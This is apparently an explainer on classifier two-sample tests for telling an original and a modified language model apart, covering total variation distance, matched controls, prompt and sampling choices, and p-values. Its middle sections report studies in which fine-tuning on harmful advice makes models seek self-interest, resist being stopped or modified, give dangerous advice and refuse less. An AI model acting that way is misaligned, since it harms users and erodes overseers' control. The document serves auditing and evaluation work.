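# Classifiers that tell two versions of a language model apart, and what they measure

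## What a classifier between two model versions can show

Developers often train a released language model further for a new job, correct its faults, remove material it should never have learned, or replace it with a new version under the same name. One way to find out what such a change did to the model's behaviour is to give both versions the same prompts and train a classifier (a program that learns from labelled examples to sort items into classes) to identify which version wrote each answer. The evaluator then measures how often the classifier is right on answers it has never seen. If the two versions behave alike, the classifier can do no better than chance.

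*Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (Sun, Yin and colleagues, 2025) trained classifiers to tell many models apart by their text, including two versions of Qwen2.5-7B, a fairly small open model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The base version has had only pretraining, in which it learned to continue text from a very large collection. The instruct version is the same model after further training to follow instructions and answer questions. In these experiments, each model usually writes 11,000 texts. The classifier learns from 10,000 of them and is tested on the other 1,000. It identified the right Qwen version 96.8% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

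The 96.8% result shows that instruction training changes a model, which nobody doubted. It is less obvious what else follows from it.

### Terms and origins

*Fine-tuning* is further training of an existing model, usually on a smaller and more specialised set of examples. The *original model* is the model before the change under study, and the *modified model* is the same model afterwards. Many papers call the original model the "base model", a phrase that also means a model with pretraining only. The original model in the Qwen pair is a base model in both senses. The *discriminator* is the classifier that tells the original and modified models apart, and its *held-out accuracy* is its share of correct answers on texts it did not train on.

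*Unlearning Isn't Invisible* (Chen, Pal and colleagues, 2026) describes *unlearning* as an attempt to remove chosen data or knowledge from a trained model while keeping its performance on everything else. *Model diffing* is the search for systematic differences between two models without deciding in advance what to look for. A *fine-tuning audit* examines a fine-tuned model for behaviour that came from the training, including behaviour that nobody declared or intended. In all of these, the evaluator usually cares about a *target property*, such as a tendency to give harmful advice or knowledge of a certain book. Any other difference that lets the discriminator tell the models apart is an *artifact*.

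Statisticians used classifiers to compare sets of samples before language-model researchers did. A *two-sample test* checks whether two sets of samples come from the same distribution, and *On Multivariate Goodness-of-Fit and Two-Sample Testing* (Friedman, 2003) showed how a classifier can serve as one. *Generating Sentences from a Continuous Space* (Bowman, Vilnis and colleagues, 2015) applied the approach to generated text. The researchers had models fill in the last fifth of sentences from novels and trained classifiers to tell the results from the real sentences. *Adversarial Evaluation of Dialogue Models* (Kannan and Vinyals, 2017) applied it to email replies, and its classifier distinguished machine replies from human ones 62.5% of the time, partly by length. Around the same time, *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests* (Lopez-Paz and Oquab, 2016) worked out the statistics of these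 tests. The text-generation studies compared machine text with human writing, and considered a generator good if it fooled the classifier. When the comparison is between two versions of one model, both sets of text are machine-written, and the interesting outcome is the classifier telling them apart.

### Did anything change?

People use a single number, the classifier's accuracy, to answer three questions: whether anything changed between the versions, how much changed, and whether a specific property changed. The method works much better for some of these questions than for others.

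A classifier can directly test whether anything changed between two versions of a model. If both versions produce the same distribution of answers, no classifier can beat 50% on new answers except by luck, and the test procedure estimates how high a score luck could produce. A score too high to attribute to luck is evidence of a change, whatever differences the classifier used. Gao, Liang and Guestrin address the same question for customers who use a model over the internet and suspect that the provider has changed it without telling them. The customer samples answers from the service and from a trusted copy, then tests whether the two sets come from the same distribution.

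If a classifier can tell two versions apart, that is evidence that their outputs differ, but outputs can differ for many reasons. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) lists fine-tuning, quantization (storing the model's numbers at lower precision), distillation into another model and edits to the standing instructions. It also lists hardware, compiler settings and requests sent to a wrongly configured server, which can change the outputs without changing the model itself.

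Tests of equality check whether two models differ at all, "which every useful update does" (Usama and Qadir, 2026, *Where Did the Update Go?*), so the answer is often already known. *High Probability Lower Bounds for the Total Variation Distance* (Michel and Näf, 2020) follows Friedman in making the more general objection that two real samples almost never come from exactly the same distribution, so with enough data and a flexible enough classifier the test will always find a difference. Detecting a difference is useful when the two models might be identical, for instance when a provider claims to be serving the same model as last month. It tells us little when everyone knows the model was fine-tuned.

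### How much changed, in one sense of "much"

Held-out accuracy does measure an amount. Write P for the distribution of the original model's outputs and Q for the modified model's. The *total variation distance*, TV for short, is the largest difference in probability that P and Q give to any one set of outputs:

TV = the maximum, over all sets A of outputs, of |P(A) − Q(A)|

It is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they have no outputs in common. A discriminator amounts to a choice of A, namely the set of outputs it attributes to the original model. It is right about the original's outputs with probability P(A) and right about the modified model's with probability 1 − Q(A). Balanced accuracy is the average of these two:

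balanced accuracy = ½ [P(A) + 1 − Q(A)] = ½ [1 + P(A) − Q(A)]

The best possible discriminator chooses the A that makes P(A) − Q(A) as large as it can be, and that largest value is TV. So

**best balanced accuracy = ½ (1 + TV)**

*Discriminative Estimation of Total Variation Distance* (Tao, Xu and colleagues, 2024) states the same result as an error rate, with ½ − ½ TV as the smallest possible error. When there are equally many outputs from each model, balanced accuracy equals plain accuracy. When there are many prompts, P and Q describe the answers pooled over the evaluator's chosen prompts, so a different set of prompts can give a different distance for the same two models.

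To see what kind of amount this is, suppose someone writes that a painkiller hasn't worked, and only three replies are possible. The table shows how often the original model and three imaginary modified models give each reply.

| Reply | Original | Reworded | Harmful | Reworded and harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Ask a pharmacist." | 50% | 20% | 49% | 20% |
| "You could ask a pharmacist." | 50% | 80% | 49% | 78% |
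| "Double the dose." | 0% | 0% | 2% | 2% |
| TV from the original | | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.30 |
| Best balanced accuracy | | 65% | 51% | 65% |

With a finite list of outputs, TV is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two models' probabilities. For the reworded model that is ½ (0.30 + 0.30 + 0) = 0.30. The best discriminator attributes the blunt reply to the original and the polite one to the reworded model. It is right on 50% of the original's replies and 80% of the reworded model's, for an average accuracy of 65%. The harmful model, which tells one patient in fifty to double the dose, has a distance of ½ (0.01 + 0.01 + 0.02) = 0.02, so no discriminator can exceed 51% accuracy on it.

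The model in the last column has both the new politeness and the dangerous advice, but it is exactly as distinguishable as the model with only the politeness. An evaluator who saw only the 65% could not tell which of the two models was being tested.

So the formula weights each difference by how often it occurs, not by how much it matters. Michel and Näf give the general rule that if the modified model behaves like the original except for something new in a share δ of its outputs, TV is at most δ. A new behaviour in 1% of answers can therefore raise the best possible accuracy to at most 50.5%. When they simulated a 1% difference with numerical data, a classifier trained on 10,000 samples from each side did not detect it at the usual cutoff.

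Accuracy can also be high when each difference is small. Bischoff, Darcher and colleagues (2024), in *A Practical Guide to Sample-based Statistical Distances for Evaluating Generative Models*, shift each dimension of a data set by a quarter of a standard deviation and find that accuracy rises with the number of dimensions. With that shift, the best possible accuracy for independent, normally distributed measurements is 55% with one measurement and 89% with a hundred. Small differences in word preference can likewise add up over the hundreds of words in a long answer. Sun and colleagues found that accuracy rose as their classifier was given more of each text, and levelled off beyond about 256 tokens (word pieces).

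All this applies to the best possible discriminator, which nobody has. A real discriminator with balanced accuracy a shows only that TV is at least 2a − 1, a bound that *Lessons Learned from the Training of GANs on Artificial Datasets* (2020) proves for equal classes. For the Qwen pair, ignoring sampling error in the accuracy, the bound is 2 × 0.968 − 1, or about 0.94. The maximum is 1, so a better classifier could raise the bound only slightly.

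A low accuracy may mean that the models are similar or that the classifier is poor. On the same collection of sentences, Bowman and colleagues got 78% from a classifier that used only which words occurred and 89% from a neural network that also used their order. The implied lower bounds on TV are 0.57 and 0.78. Bischoff and colleagues built a case in which the best possible accuracy is known to be 65%, and a network with too few samples or too few internal units scored about 50%, as if the distributions were the same. To check for poor classifiers, Li, Monroe and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Learning for Neural Dialogue Generation*, first ran theirs on problems with known answers, such as telling human dialogue from other human dialogue (where the accuracy should be 50%) and real dialogue from random utterances (where it should be 100%).

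### Did a named property change?

The evaluator usually wants to know this, and can't learn it from accuracy alone. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) reports a case close to the toy table. It compares Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with a test copy fine-tuned on risky financial advice, using prompts from real chatbot conversations. Another language model judged which descriptions fitted which version. The description "provides advice that is unethical, dangerous, or harmful" pointed to the right model every time it applied, but it applied to only 3.4% of cases. The average answer also shrank from 495.8 tokens to 68.1 after fine-tuning.

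Kempf and colleagues did not train a discriminator on this pair, but we can guess how one would perform. If it used harmful advice and guessed on everything else, it would be right about 52% of the time. If it counted tokens, it would probably do far better. High accuracy would then mostly reflect that the answers had become shorter, so it would be a poor measure of misalignment.

Other updates also change behavior outside their intended area. Usama and Qadir specified in advance which inputs each update was meant to affect, then counted changed decisions, mainly on multiple-choice questions. When they used LoRA, a common form of fine-tuning, only about 7–36% of the decisions changed by subject-area or policy updates fell inside the specified region. One medical update changed 9.9% of the decisions outside its region, while accuracy on those decisions rose by 1.1 points. A classifier run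 on general prompts would encounter a good deal of this spillover. Similarly, Chen and colleagues' classifiers could detect with over 90% accuracy that a model had undergone unlearning, even on prompts unrelated to the removed material. On such prompts, the classifiers must have detected more than missing knowledge of the forgotten subject.

An overall score can also hide a real change. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, fine-tuned two small models on subtly harmful medical advice and found a clear shift towards self-interested behaviour and compliance with harmful requests. A single score across all the test questions would not have shown this shift, because it occurred in only a few dimensions.

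Measuring a property directly can show whether it differs between two versions. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) compares the rates of eight named behaviours before and after fine-tuning, using identical prompts. It also measures capability and refusal, so that a model that has only become less competent or less willing to answer isn't mistaken for one whose character has changed. Audits need more than this kind of comparison, because the auditor may not know which behaviour to measure. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* reports that existing comparisons of a fine-tuned model with its base fail to isolate the unusual behaviours that auditors look for.

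### The usual artifacts

Style is the most familiar artifact. When Kempf and colleagues compared two releases of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, tables appeared in 0.7% of one release's answers and 13.9% of the other's. Sampling settings, the rules for picking each next word from the model's probabilities, can matter as much as the model. Li and colleagues could tell a dialogue model's output from human dialogue with about 95% accuracy when the model always took the most likely word, but only about 63% when it drew words at random. General damage from training is harder to recognise as an artifact because it is a real change in behaviour. When Kempf and colleagues compared Google's Gemma with a copy trained to assume that its user is female, they found that the copy's answers were shorter, less detailed and occasionally broken, but they never found the assumption. Dataset differences arise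 because fine-tuning examples have their own topics and vocabulary. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) finds marks of such data in a model's internal activity even while the model processes unrelated text.

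## Choosing the reference model, the prompts and the sampling settings

An evaluator can remove several of these artifacts before training a classifier by asking both models the same questions, on the same server and at the same temperature. Otherwise, the classifier can succeed by detecting differences in these conditions, without learning anything about the models.

### The original model, a second sample and a matched control

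The obvious reference is the original model. Comparing it with the modified model shows whether behaviour changed, and sometimes that is enough.

Comparing a modified model with its original can't show which part of the modification caused a difference, because further training changes a model even when the training data are harmless. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) trained three open models for one epoch on Dolly, an ordinary collection of instructions and answers. Their scores for harmful responses rose substantially, to between 0.20 and 0.30 on a scale that runs to 1. If the data had been suspicious, a comparison with the original models could easily have led the researchers to blame the data for the whole rise.

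A *null comparison* is the whole procedure run on two independent samples from the same model. A discriminator should score about 50%, with some variation by chance. A score well above that suggests a fault in the procedure, such as a formatting error in one of the files. The two samples should go through the same steps as in the real comparison. If the original model's answers come from one server and the modified model's from another, the null comparison should take one sample from each server.

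A *matched control* is a model trained in the same way and for as long as the modified model, but without the content meant to change the target property. Researchers who study unlearning usually use a model retrained from scratch without the forget set for a similar purpose. The table shows what can cause a difference in each comparison when the prompts and settings are the same.

| Comparison | Chance | Further training as such | The content under study |
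|---|---|---|---|
| Original and a second sample of the original | yes | no | no |
| Original and matched control | yes | yes | no |
| Original and modified | yes | yes | yes |
| Matched control and modified | yes | no | yes |

Besides chance, a difference between the original and modified models can come from fine-tuning in general or from the specific change being studied, and a single accuracy can't separate the two. Measuring the accuracy for a matched control against the original, and subtracting it, doesn't separate them either. In the imaginary painkiller example, suppose that any fine-tuning makes the model more polite, so that the "reworded" model is the matched control and the "reworded and harmful" model is the modified one. The best discriminator tells each of them from the original with 65% accuracy, so subtraction would suggest that the harmful content had no effect. A direct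 comparison of the two models does detect it. They differ only in the 2% of replies that have changed from "You could ask a pharmacist" to "Double the dose", so the total variation distance is 0.02 and the best accuracy is 51%. This is only one percentage point above chance, but the whole difference comes from the dangerous advice.

How closely a control must match depends on which explanation the evaluator wants to rule out. *One Risk Down, Another Up* (2025) examined safety defences that reduced one risk and increased another. As controls, it fine-tuned the same base models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with a matched amount of updating. In one case, an unlearning method raised a risk it wasn't aimed at by 35.2%, while the mathematics training lowered that risk by 5.8%. This is decent evidence that not just any training would have raised the risk, but weaker evidence that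 the unlearning data in particular raised it, because mathematics problems differ from those data in both topic and format.

*CANARY* (2026) compared harmful medical advice with two harmless alternatives, a legal persona and sequences of random tokens. Neither alternative produced a signal in its detector, which reads a model's internal activity, or led to harmful answers on 30 test prompts. The random tokens test whether any disturbance of the model would trigger the detector, and the persona tests whether learning any new manner would. A discriminator that reads the answers might still have detected the persona easily, since a model can sound like a lawyer without giving harmful answers.

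For 12 of its 13 harmful datasets, *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* trains a more closely matched control on the same prompts, with good answers in place of the bad ones. It also keeps the same configuration and random seed (the number that fixes the random choices made during training).

### Kaplan's known doses

Kaplan's study of October 2026 combines these designs. Kaplan took 6,000 medical questions, each with a correct answer and a subtly harmful one, and fine-tuned models on mixtures of the two. The *dose* is the share of harmful answers in the mixture. The 0% dose is the matched control, with the same questions, number of examples and training settings. Kaplan trained the main model, Qwen3.5-9B, which can reason step by step before it answers, at eleven doses from 0% to 100%, and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which has no reasoning phase, at four. An evaluator can use a series of doses to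 see where detection begins, which a single extreme case would not show.

The test prompts fell into three groups, none of them about medicine. Thirty questions on self-interest tested whether the model turns down resources, access or influence that its task doesn't require. Another thirty tested whether it accepts being stopped or modified. Each of these sixty questions had six wordings. The third group was 35 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard test set, bringing the total to 395 prompts. A separate language model judged whether each reply was aligned, and *drift* is the difference in the share of aligned replies between a given dose and the 0% control.

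For the null comparison, every model answered every prompt twice in each configuration. Across 40 configurations, the two samples typically differed by about 3 percentage points on self-interest, but the differences went in both directions and averaged 0.6 points. The 95% confidence interval excluded zero in 2 of the 40 cases, as expected by chance.

Kaplan then worked out the smallest drift that the test would detect 80% of the time. This is 2.8 standard errors, the sum of 1.96 for the usual 5% cutoff and 0.84 for the 80% detection rate. On self-interest it came to about 3 points for Qwen with reasoning on, where nearly all replies are aligned and so vary little. For Llama, and for Qwen with reasoning off, it was 6.5 to 11 points. On the 35 harmful requests it was 11 to 23 points. Halving any of these figures takes four times as many questions. Rewording old questions helps less than adding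 new ones, because answers to different wordings of the same question tend to agree.

The main result depended on whether reasoning was on or off. The table gives Qwen's drift on self-interest, in percentage points, for the same fine-tuned models under both settings.

| Harmful share of training answers | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning on | 0.0 | −0.9 | −1.2 | −8.7 | −12.1 |
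| Reasoning off | −4.7 | −15.0 | −30.4 | −36.1 | −42.9 |

With reasoning on, the judge could not tell a model trained on three-quarters harmful advice from one trained only on correct advice. With reasoning off, the same model gave the aligned answer 30 points less often. In a separate run with the same share of harmful advice, 256 tokens of reasoning, usually cut off unfinished, reduced the drift from 21 points to 5. Misaligned reasoning led to an aligned answer in fewer than 2% of replies, so the model wasn't reaching bad conclusions and then hiding them. Kaplan suggests that the training examples, which contained no reasoning, mainly changed how the model answers directly, but didn't test this. An evaluator who tested only with reasoning on would have badly misjudged the effect of the training, even though the result was accurate for that setting.

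The matched control was also useful because fine-tuning on *correct* advice itself changed the models' behavior. It lowered Llama's refusal rate on harmful requests by 19 percentage points relative to the unmodified model, and Qwen's, with reasoning off, by 31 points. (Kaplan had not planned these comparisons in advance, though they agree with the Dolly result.) The unmodified Qwen almost never used up its token allowance before answering, but the correct-advice model did so at least once on 30% of the prompts, and the fully harmful one on 40%. Someone who knew only whether the model had run out of tokens could therefore tell the unmodified model from the harmful one with about 70% accuracy, but the control from the harmful one with only 55%.

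These results have clear limits. Both models are small, and most doses had a single training run. The comparisons with reasoning turned on also mixed server instances, and the unmodified model's readings varied by up to about 3 points between instances. A second topic, risky versus prudent financial advice, gave a large drift on Llama (41 points) but only a marginal one on Qwen with reasoning turned on. Kaplan also used a judge with fixed questions, whereas the method described here trains a discriminator.

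The same design works for discriminators, because it doesn't depend on how one measures the difference. An evaluator can train one discriminator on two samples of the control, where it should score about 50%, and others on the control and each dose, and see where accuracy begins to rise. But the controls have to be better, because a discriminator learns afresh from each pair of models and will use style if that helps tell them apart. The judge applies the same rubric to both sides, so most of its biases cancel, and style has no bearing on its task. In the financial experiment, the risky answers came from a published dataset, while another language model wrote the prudent ones to match them in length and tone. That probably had little effect on the judge's scores for self-interest, but a discriminator might learn to recognise that model's phrasing and score well without using risk at all.

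It would also need more text. Two replies to each of 395 prompts give 790 replies per configuration, while Sun and colleagues usually trained their classifier on 10,000 texts per model.

### Which prompts to use

Both models should get the same prompts and answer each one the same number of times. Otherwise, the discriminator may just learn which topics go with which model. The evaluator also has to choose between prompts that call for the target property and prompts unrelated to it.

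Prompts that call for the property make it appear more often, which gives a discriminator more evidence. Kempf and colleagues saw little harmful advice in everyday conversations, but when Kaplan asked the fully harmful Qwen new medical questions with reasoning off, 54% of its answers were harmful, while none of the control's were. A discriminator that only recognised those harmful answers would be right about 77% of the time.

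If the prompts come from the same subject as the training data, however, a difference may show only that the model learned what it was taught. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* studies misbehaviour that spreads beyond the training subject, so it sorts its 3,202 test items into 15 subjects and drops those that match the training data. For a model fine-tuned on insecure code, for example, requests for malware don't count. The controls got the same questions and showed almost no increase in misbehaviour, so the bad answers probably aren't just what pointed questions would provoke from any model.

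High accuracy on well-chosen prompts doesn't prove that the discriminator used the target property. If the prompts are about medicine, for example, it could be detecting that the model has become terse on every subject. Running the same comparison on unrelated prompts, such as questions about cooking, helps to check this. If accuracy is just as high on those, the discriminator is probably relying on something general. If accuracy falls to chance, the difference is confined to medicine, which is encouraging, though the model could still have become terse only on that subject.

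Answers to unrelated prompts are good evidence of how far a change has spread, as when Chen and colleagues detected unlearning from answers about other subjects, but they can't show what the change was. In *FLIPS*, Richardeau, Dashyan and colleagues (2026) asked models for random sequences of two symbols or words, such as "car" and "sun", and trained classifiers on the statistical quirks of the results. Given 32 answers, the classifiers picked out the right configuration from 237 candidates 77% of the time. Five of the candidates were models with weights edited to disable refusals, and the classifiers identified these about 75% of the time from sequences that contained no refusals or harmful answers.

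A narrow set of prompts can also miss a change altogether. Much research on this kind of misalignment relies on eight open-ended questions. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* found that models trained on either of two datasets, one of insecure code and one of bad mathematics, gave no misaligned answers to those questions. On the paper's broader set of prompts, discrimination rose by 18% of the maximum possible increase after training on the insecure code, and deception rose by 31% of the maximum possible increase after training on the bad mathematics.

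Kaplan adds that the reference model's scores shouldn't start at the top or bottom of the scale. With reasoning on, a second judge gave 97% of the control's replies the highest of seven grades, so the grades couldn't show an improvement and could hardly show a subtle decline.

### Settings that have to match

The same model can give recognisably different answers under different settings. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (Zhang, Zhang and Qin, 2026) presents IRIS, a method for checking which model an online service is running. Like *FLIPS*, it asks for random strings, but shorter ones, such as sixteen coin flips or eight digits. To find out which settings a classifier can detect, the researchers varied the settings of a fixed model and gave the classifier only features that don't depend on length or format. The table shows the AUC, the probability that the classifier scores a random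 sample from one group above a random sample from the other. Chance is 0.5, and each sample pools eight answers.

| What differs, with the model held fixed | AUC |
|---|---|
| Temperature 0 and any higher temperature | 0.99 |
| Neighbouring temperatures in the normal range | 0.58 |
| Minimal and high reasoning effort | 0.92 |
| Two providers of Qwen3-235B, at 16-bit and 8-bit precision | 1.00 |
| Two providers of Llama-3.3-70B, at different precisions | 0.85 |
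| Two providers of DeepSeek-V3.2, at 4-bit and 8-bit precision | 0.67 |

*Temperature* controls how much randomness goes into choosing each token. At zero the model nearly always takes the most likely one, and one model in the study returned the same sixteen flips 80 times out of 80. Smaller changes in temperature seem harmless in the table, but Richardeau and colleagues' classifiers distinguished temperatures only 0.2 apart, with just 5% as many errors as random guessing. Those classifiers had 32 answers of at least a hundred symbols each, whereas IRIS had eight short ones. Evaluators who compare long answers should therefore not assume that a small mismatch in temperature will go undetected. They should also train and test the discriminator at the temperature that interests them, because *Fingerprinting Inference Systems of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that classifiers trained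 at one temperature lost much of their accuracy at another.

*Truncation* settings exclude unlikely tokens, for instance by allowing only the fifty most likely. When Zhang and colleagues asked for a number from a range of a hundred, a local copy of Qwen3-8B gave 3 different answers in 120 tries, and a commercial service offering the same model gave 24 in 100. The local copy used both truncation and lower precision, so the difference can't be attributed to either alone. Default settings are worth checking because developers publish their own with each model, and they may differ between two releases.

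*Maximum length* matters most when one model writes longer replies than the other. Kaplan discarded replies that hit the limit and asked again, then found signs that this had hidden part of the drift, because the longest deliberations seemed to contain more of it. It is safer to use the same limit for both models and count the replies that reach it.

The *chat template* is the set of markers that show where the user's turn ends and the model's begins, and the *system prompt* is the standing instruction placed before the conversation. Both are part of the input, so if either differs, the two models receive different inputs. Templates can hide such mismatches. Some insert a default system prompt if the evaluator supplies none, and Qwen3.5's template contains the switch that turns reasoning on and off. System prompts can be hard to recognise from the output. In *FLIPS*, the classifiers identified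 a configuration with a prompt known to encourage harmful answers 86% of the time, but the rates were only 57% and 55% for prompts that gave the model a conservative or a liberal persona, respectively.

*Numerical precision* is easier to test in isolation on one's own machine, and Zhang and colleagues did so with small Qwen3 models at 4 and 16 bits. They set the classifier to flag about 5% of the 16-bit model's own answers. With length features removed, it flagged 35% of the 4-bit answers from the smallest model, which has 0.6 billion parameters, and all of those from the 4-billion-parameter model. They also ran a null comparison to check that the classifier didn't find differences between any two batches of text. It flagged at most 3% of answers when they compared two independent 16-bit runs of the smallest model. When the prompt asked for a single number, the classifier flagged 6% of the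 4-bit answers with length features and none without them.

The provider can matter even when the advertised precision is the same. Zhang and colleagues compared companies that serve the same open models and could tell apart 14 of 15 pairs. Some of the clearest differences were between companies that all advertised 8-bit versions of Mistral-Nemo. The only pair they couldn't tell apart was two 16-bit services for Llama-3.3-70B.

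Random strings bring out such differences unusually well, and ordinary prose may hide many of them. The same researchers trained a simple classifier on prose that Gao, Liang and Guestrin had collected from nine providers. It identified the right provider 13% of the time in one test and 9% in another, where chance is 11%. But prose does not hide every difference. In the same collection, the classifier separated 4-bit and 8-bit versions of Llama-3-70B from the 16-bit version almost perfectly, with AUCs of 1.00 and 0.99. For 16-bit against 32-bit, which should be nearly a null comparison, the AUC was 0.37. The researchers reasonably call this "not separable", but it is far enough from 0.5 to suggest that these figures are noisy.

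An evaluator may be unable to hold a hosted model's settings fixed. In *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, Ristea and Mavroudis (2026) sent the same request a total of 69,600 times to six OpenAI model names over two months, and recorded the code that OpenAI returns to identify the configuration behind each answer. Even the most stable name, a dated version that is supposed to stay fixed, returned 37 different codes, and no code accounted for more than 19% of any name's answers. A new code doesn't prove that the answers changed, and OpenAI doesn't document exactly what the codes mean. But an evaluator who samples the old version in March and the new one in May can't assume that only the version differs. It is better to alternate requests to the two models over the same days, and to run the null comparison also on answers from different days.

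## Training the classifier and testing its accuracy

Once both models have answered the same prompts under the same settings, the evaluator can run a classifier two-sample test. Lopez-Paz and Oquab set out the standard procedure in five steps. For two versions of a language model, it goes like this:

1. Collect equally many answers from each model, and label each answer with its source.
2. Divide the prompts at random into a training part and a test part. All the answers to a prompt go wherever the prompt goes.
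3. Train a classifier on the training part to estimate the probability that the modified model wrote a given answer.
4. Let it judge the test answers, choosing "modified" when the probability is above one half, and compute the held-out accuracy.
5. Work out how often two identical models would produce an accuracy at least this high. That is the *p-value*, and a small one is evidence that the models differ.

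Each model has to supply the same number of answers, because a classifier that labels every answer "original" would be 70% accurate if the original model wrote 70% of them. The rule about prompts in step 2 is an addition to the method of Lopez-Paz and Oquab, who shuffle individual examples. Their approach is fine when the examples are independent.

### Why the split goes by prompt

Answers to the same prompt resemble each other, especially when they come from the same model. Sun and colleagues measured the word overlap between such answers on a scale from 0 to 1. The overlap averaged 0.66 between answers from the same model and 0.50 between answers from different models.

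Suppose each model answers "Where should I go on holiday?" ten times, and the modified model usually recommends Lisbon. If the evaluator splits the data answer by answer, some of the Lisbon answers land in the training set and others in the test set. The classifier can then label the test answers correctly because it has learned to associate Lisbon with the modified model. The preference for Lisbon is a real difference between the models, but it doesn't help the classifier recognise the modified model's answer to a question about tax. The test accuracy therefore overstates how well the classifier would do on new prompts.

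Splitting the data by answer can also push accuracy below 50%. Suppose the original and modified models are identical, and each answers every prompt once. If the original's answer about volcanoes is in the training set and the modified model's is in the test set, a classifier that has learned to associate volcanoes with the original will get the test answer wrong. A score well below chance is often a sign of this kind of leak.

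*Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues, 2026) puts all the answers to a prompt in either the training set or the test set, to avoid leaks between the two. Different wordings of one question, such as the six that Kaplan wrote for each question, should also stay in the same set. Testing on a different collection of prompts is a stricter check. Sun and colleagues trained a classifier on one collection to tell four instruction-tuned models apart. It scored 96.3% on that collection and between 89.9% and 98.9% on three others.

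Test answers can also leak through the evaluator's choice of classifier. If the evaluator tries twenty classifiers and reports the one with the best test score, that score will often look significant by luck. Lopez-Paz and Oquab allow any amount of tuning inside the training part, so the usual solution is to set aside a third group of prompts for tuning.

### What the classifier reads

The simplest input to the classifier is the text of the answer. Sun and colleagues took a pretrained *embedding* model, which turns a text into a list of numbers, and trained it further to identify which language model wrote a text. A better embedding model helped most where the task was hard. Replacing the older BERT with the newer LLM2vec raised accuracy from 91.1% to 97.1% on answers from five chat services, and from 66.0% to 87.3% on text from four models that had only been pretrained.

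Training a simple classifier on the output of an unchanged embedding model takes less compute than training the embedding model too, but the embedding then determines which differences the test can detect. Lopez-Paz and Oquab found that classifiers reading raw pixels could tell computer-generated photographs from real ones almost perfectly, however good the generated ones looked, because the generated ones contained a faint checkerboard pattern. When they switched to features from a network trained on natural images, the test could separate good generators from bad ones. But Bischoff and colleagues warn that two distributions can look identical after embedding even when the original items differ.

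A classifier can also use *internal activations*, the numbers a network computes while it processes text. These are sensitive to small changes, but Kaplan points out that outside evaluators of closed models have no access to them. Two models with different weights also produce different activations for the same text, so a classifier that uses each model's own activations could score near 100% even when the answers haven't changed. Running both sets of answers through one fixed model avoids this problem.

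The evaluator must also decide whether to show the classifier the prompt. If the original model says yes to question A and no to question B, and the modified model does the reverse, each produces half yeses and half noes. A classifier that reads only the answers then can't exceed 50% accuracy, while one that also reads the questions can be right every time. In *Discriminative Calibration*, Yao and Domke (2023) prove more generally that, for the best possible classifier, adding context never makes the measured difference smaller and sometimes reveals a difference that was undetectable without it.

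A language model can also classify answers without training data, if the evaluator can describe the two candidates. *Base Models Can Detect Hidden Intentions that Prompted Classifiers Miss* (2026) compares assistants that differ in their system prompts. Its baseline gives a language model both system prompts, a question and one answer, and asks which assistant wrote the answer. It then repeats the test with the candidates in the opposite order, so that a preference for saying "A" cancels out.

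### From accuracy to a p-value

If the two models are identical, each judgement on a test answer is equivalent to a fair coin flip, so the number of correct judgements out of n follows a binomial distribution with probability ½. For large n, the accuracy is roughly normal, with mean 0.5 and standard deviation √(0.25/n).

Suppose the classifier gets 540 of 1,000 test answers right. The standard deviation is √(0.25/1,000) = 0.0158, so the result lies

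z = (0.54 − 0.50) / 0.0158 = 2.53

standard deviations above chance. Identical models would do at least this well with probability about 0.006. This is a one-sided p-value, because only a high accuracy counts as evidence of a difference.

The result is much less impressive as a measure of how much changed. The 95% lower bound on the classifier's true accuracy is

0.54 − 1.645 × √(0.54 × 0.46 / 1,000) = 0.514

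An accuracy of 51.4% means that the total variation distance is at least 2 × 0.514 − 1, or about 0.03. So the evaluator can be confident that the models differ, but the difference may be small.

With 200 test answers, the same 54% accuracy means 108 correct. That gives a z of 1.13 and a p of about 0.13 (0.14 with the exact binomial test), so the result could easily be luck.

A larger test set makes a real difference easier to detect, but it leaves fewer answers for training the classifier. Lopez-Paz and Oquab give an approximate formula for the test's *power*, the probability that it detects a real difference. At the usual 5% cutoff, a classifier with a true accuracy of 54% would detect the difference 81% of the time with 1,000 test answers, but only 30% of the time with 200. If the evaluator moved 800 of the 1,000 test answers to training, accuracy would have to rise to about 59% to keep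 the same power. Such a rise is plausible when the classifier had very few training answers to begin with, though Sun and colleagues' classifiers stopped improving at about 10,000 training texts.

### Shuffling the labels

The other way to get a p-value is a *permutation test*. The evaluator keeps the trained classifier's judgements on the test answers, shuffles the labels for which model wrote each answer, and recomputes the accuracy. After about a thousand shuffles, the p-value is roughly the share of shuffled accuracies at least as high as the real one. If the models are identical, the real labels are as arbitrary as shuffled ones, so the real accuracy should be similar to the shuffled accuracies.

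A useless classifier will miss real differences, but it won't produce false alarms more often than the chosen cutoff allows. *Two-Sample Testing via Path-based Inference* (2026) proves this limit on false alarms for any score learned on separate data, without assuming that the learning succeeded.

If the test uses several prompts, it should shuffle labels only among answers to the same prompt. Shuffling across prompts could give one prompt ten "original" answers and no "modified" ones, which can't happen in the real data if both models answered every prompt equally often. Yao and Domke do the equivalent when checking statistical software.

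The evaluator can also skip the split and use every answer for both training and testing, but then has to retrain the classifier after each shuffle, which takes a lot of computation. Bischoff and colleagues use a common compromise, five-fold cross-validation. They divide the data into five parts and train five classifiers, testing each on the part left out of its training, so every answer is used for testing once. But the five classifiers share most of their training data, so the simple binomial calculation is no longer exact.

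### Several answers to one prompt

The 1,000 test answers in the example could come from 500 prompts, with one answer from each model, or from 100 prompts, with five from each. The second design is useful when good prompts are scarce, but it gives less information about how the models differ in general.

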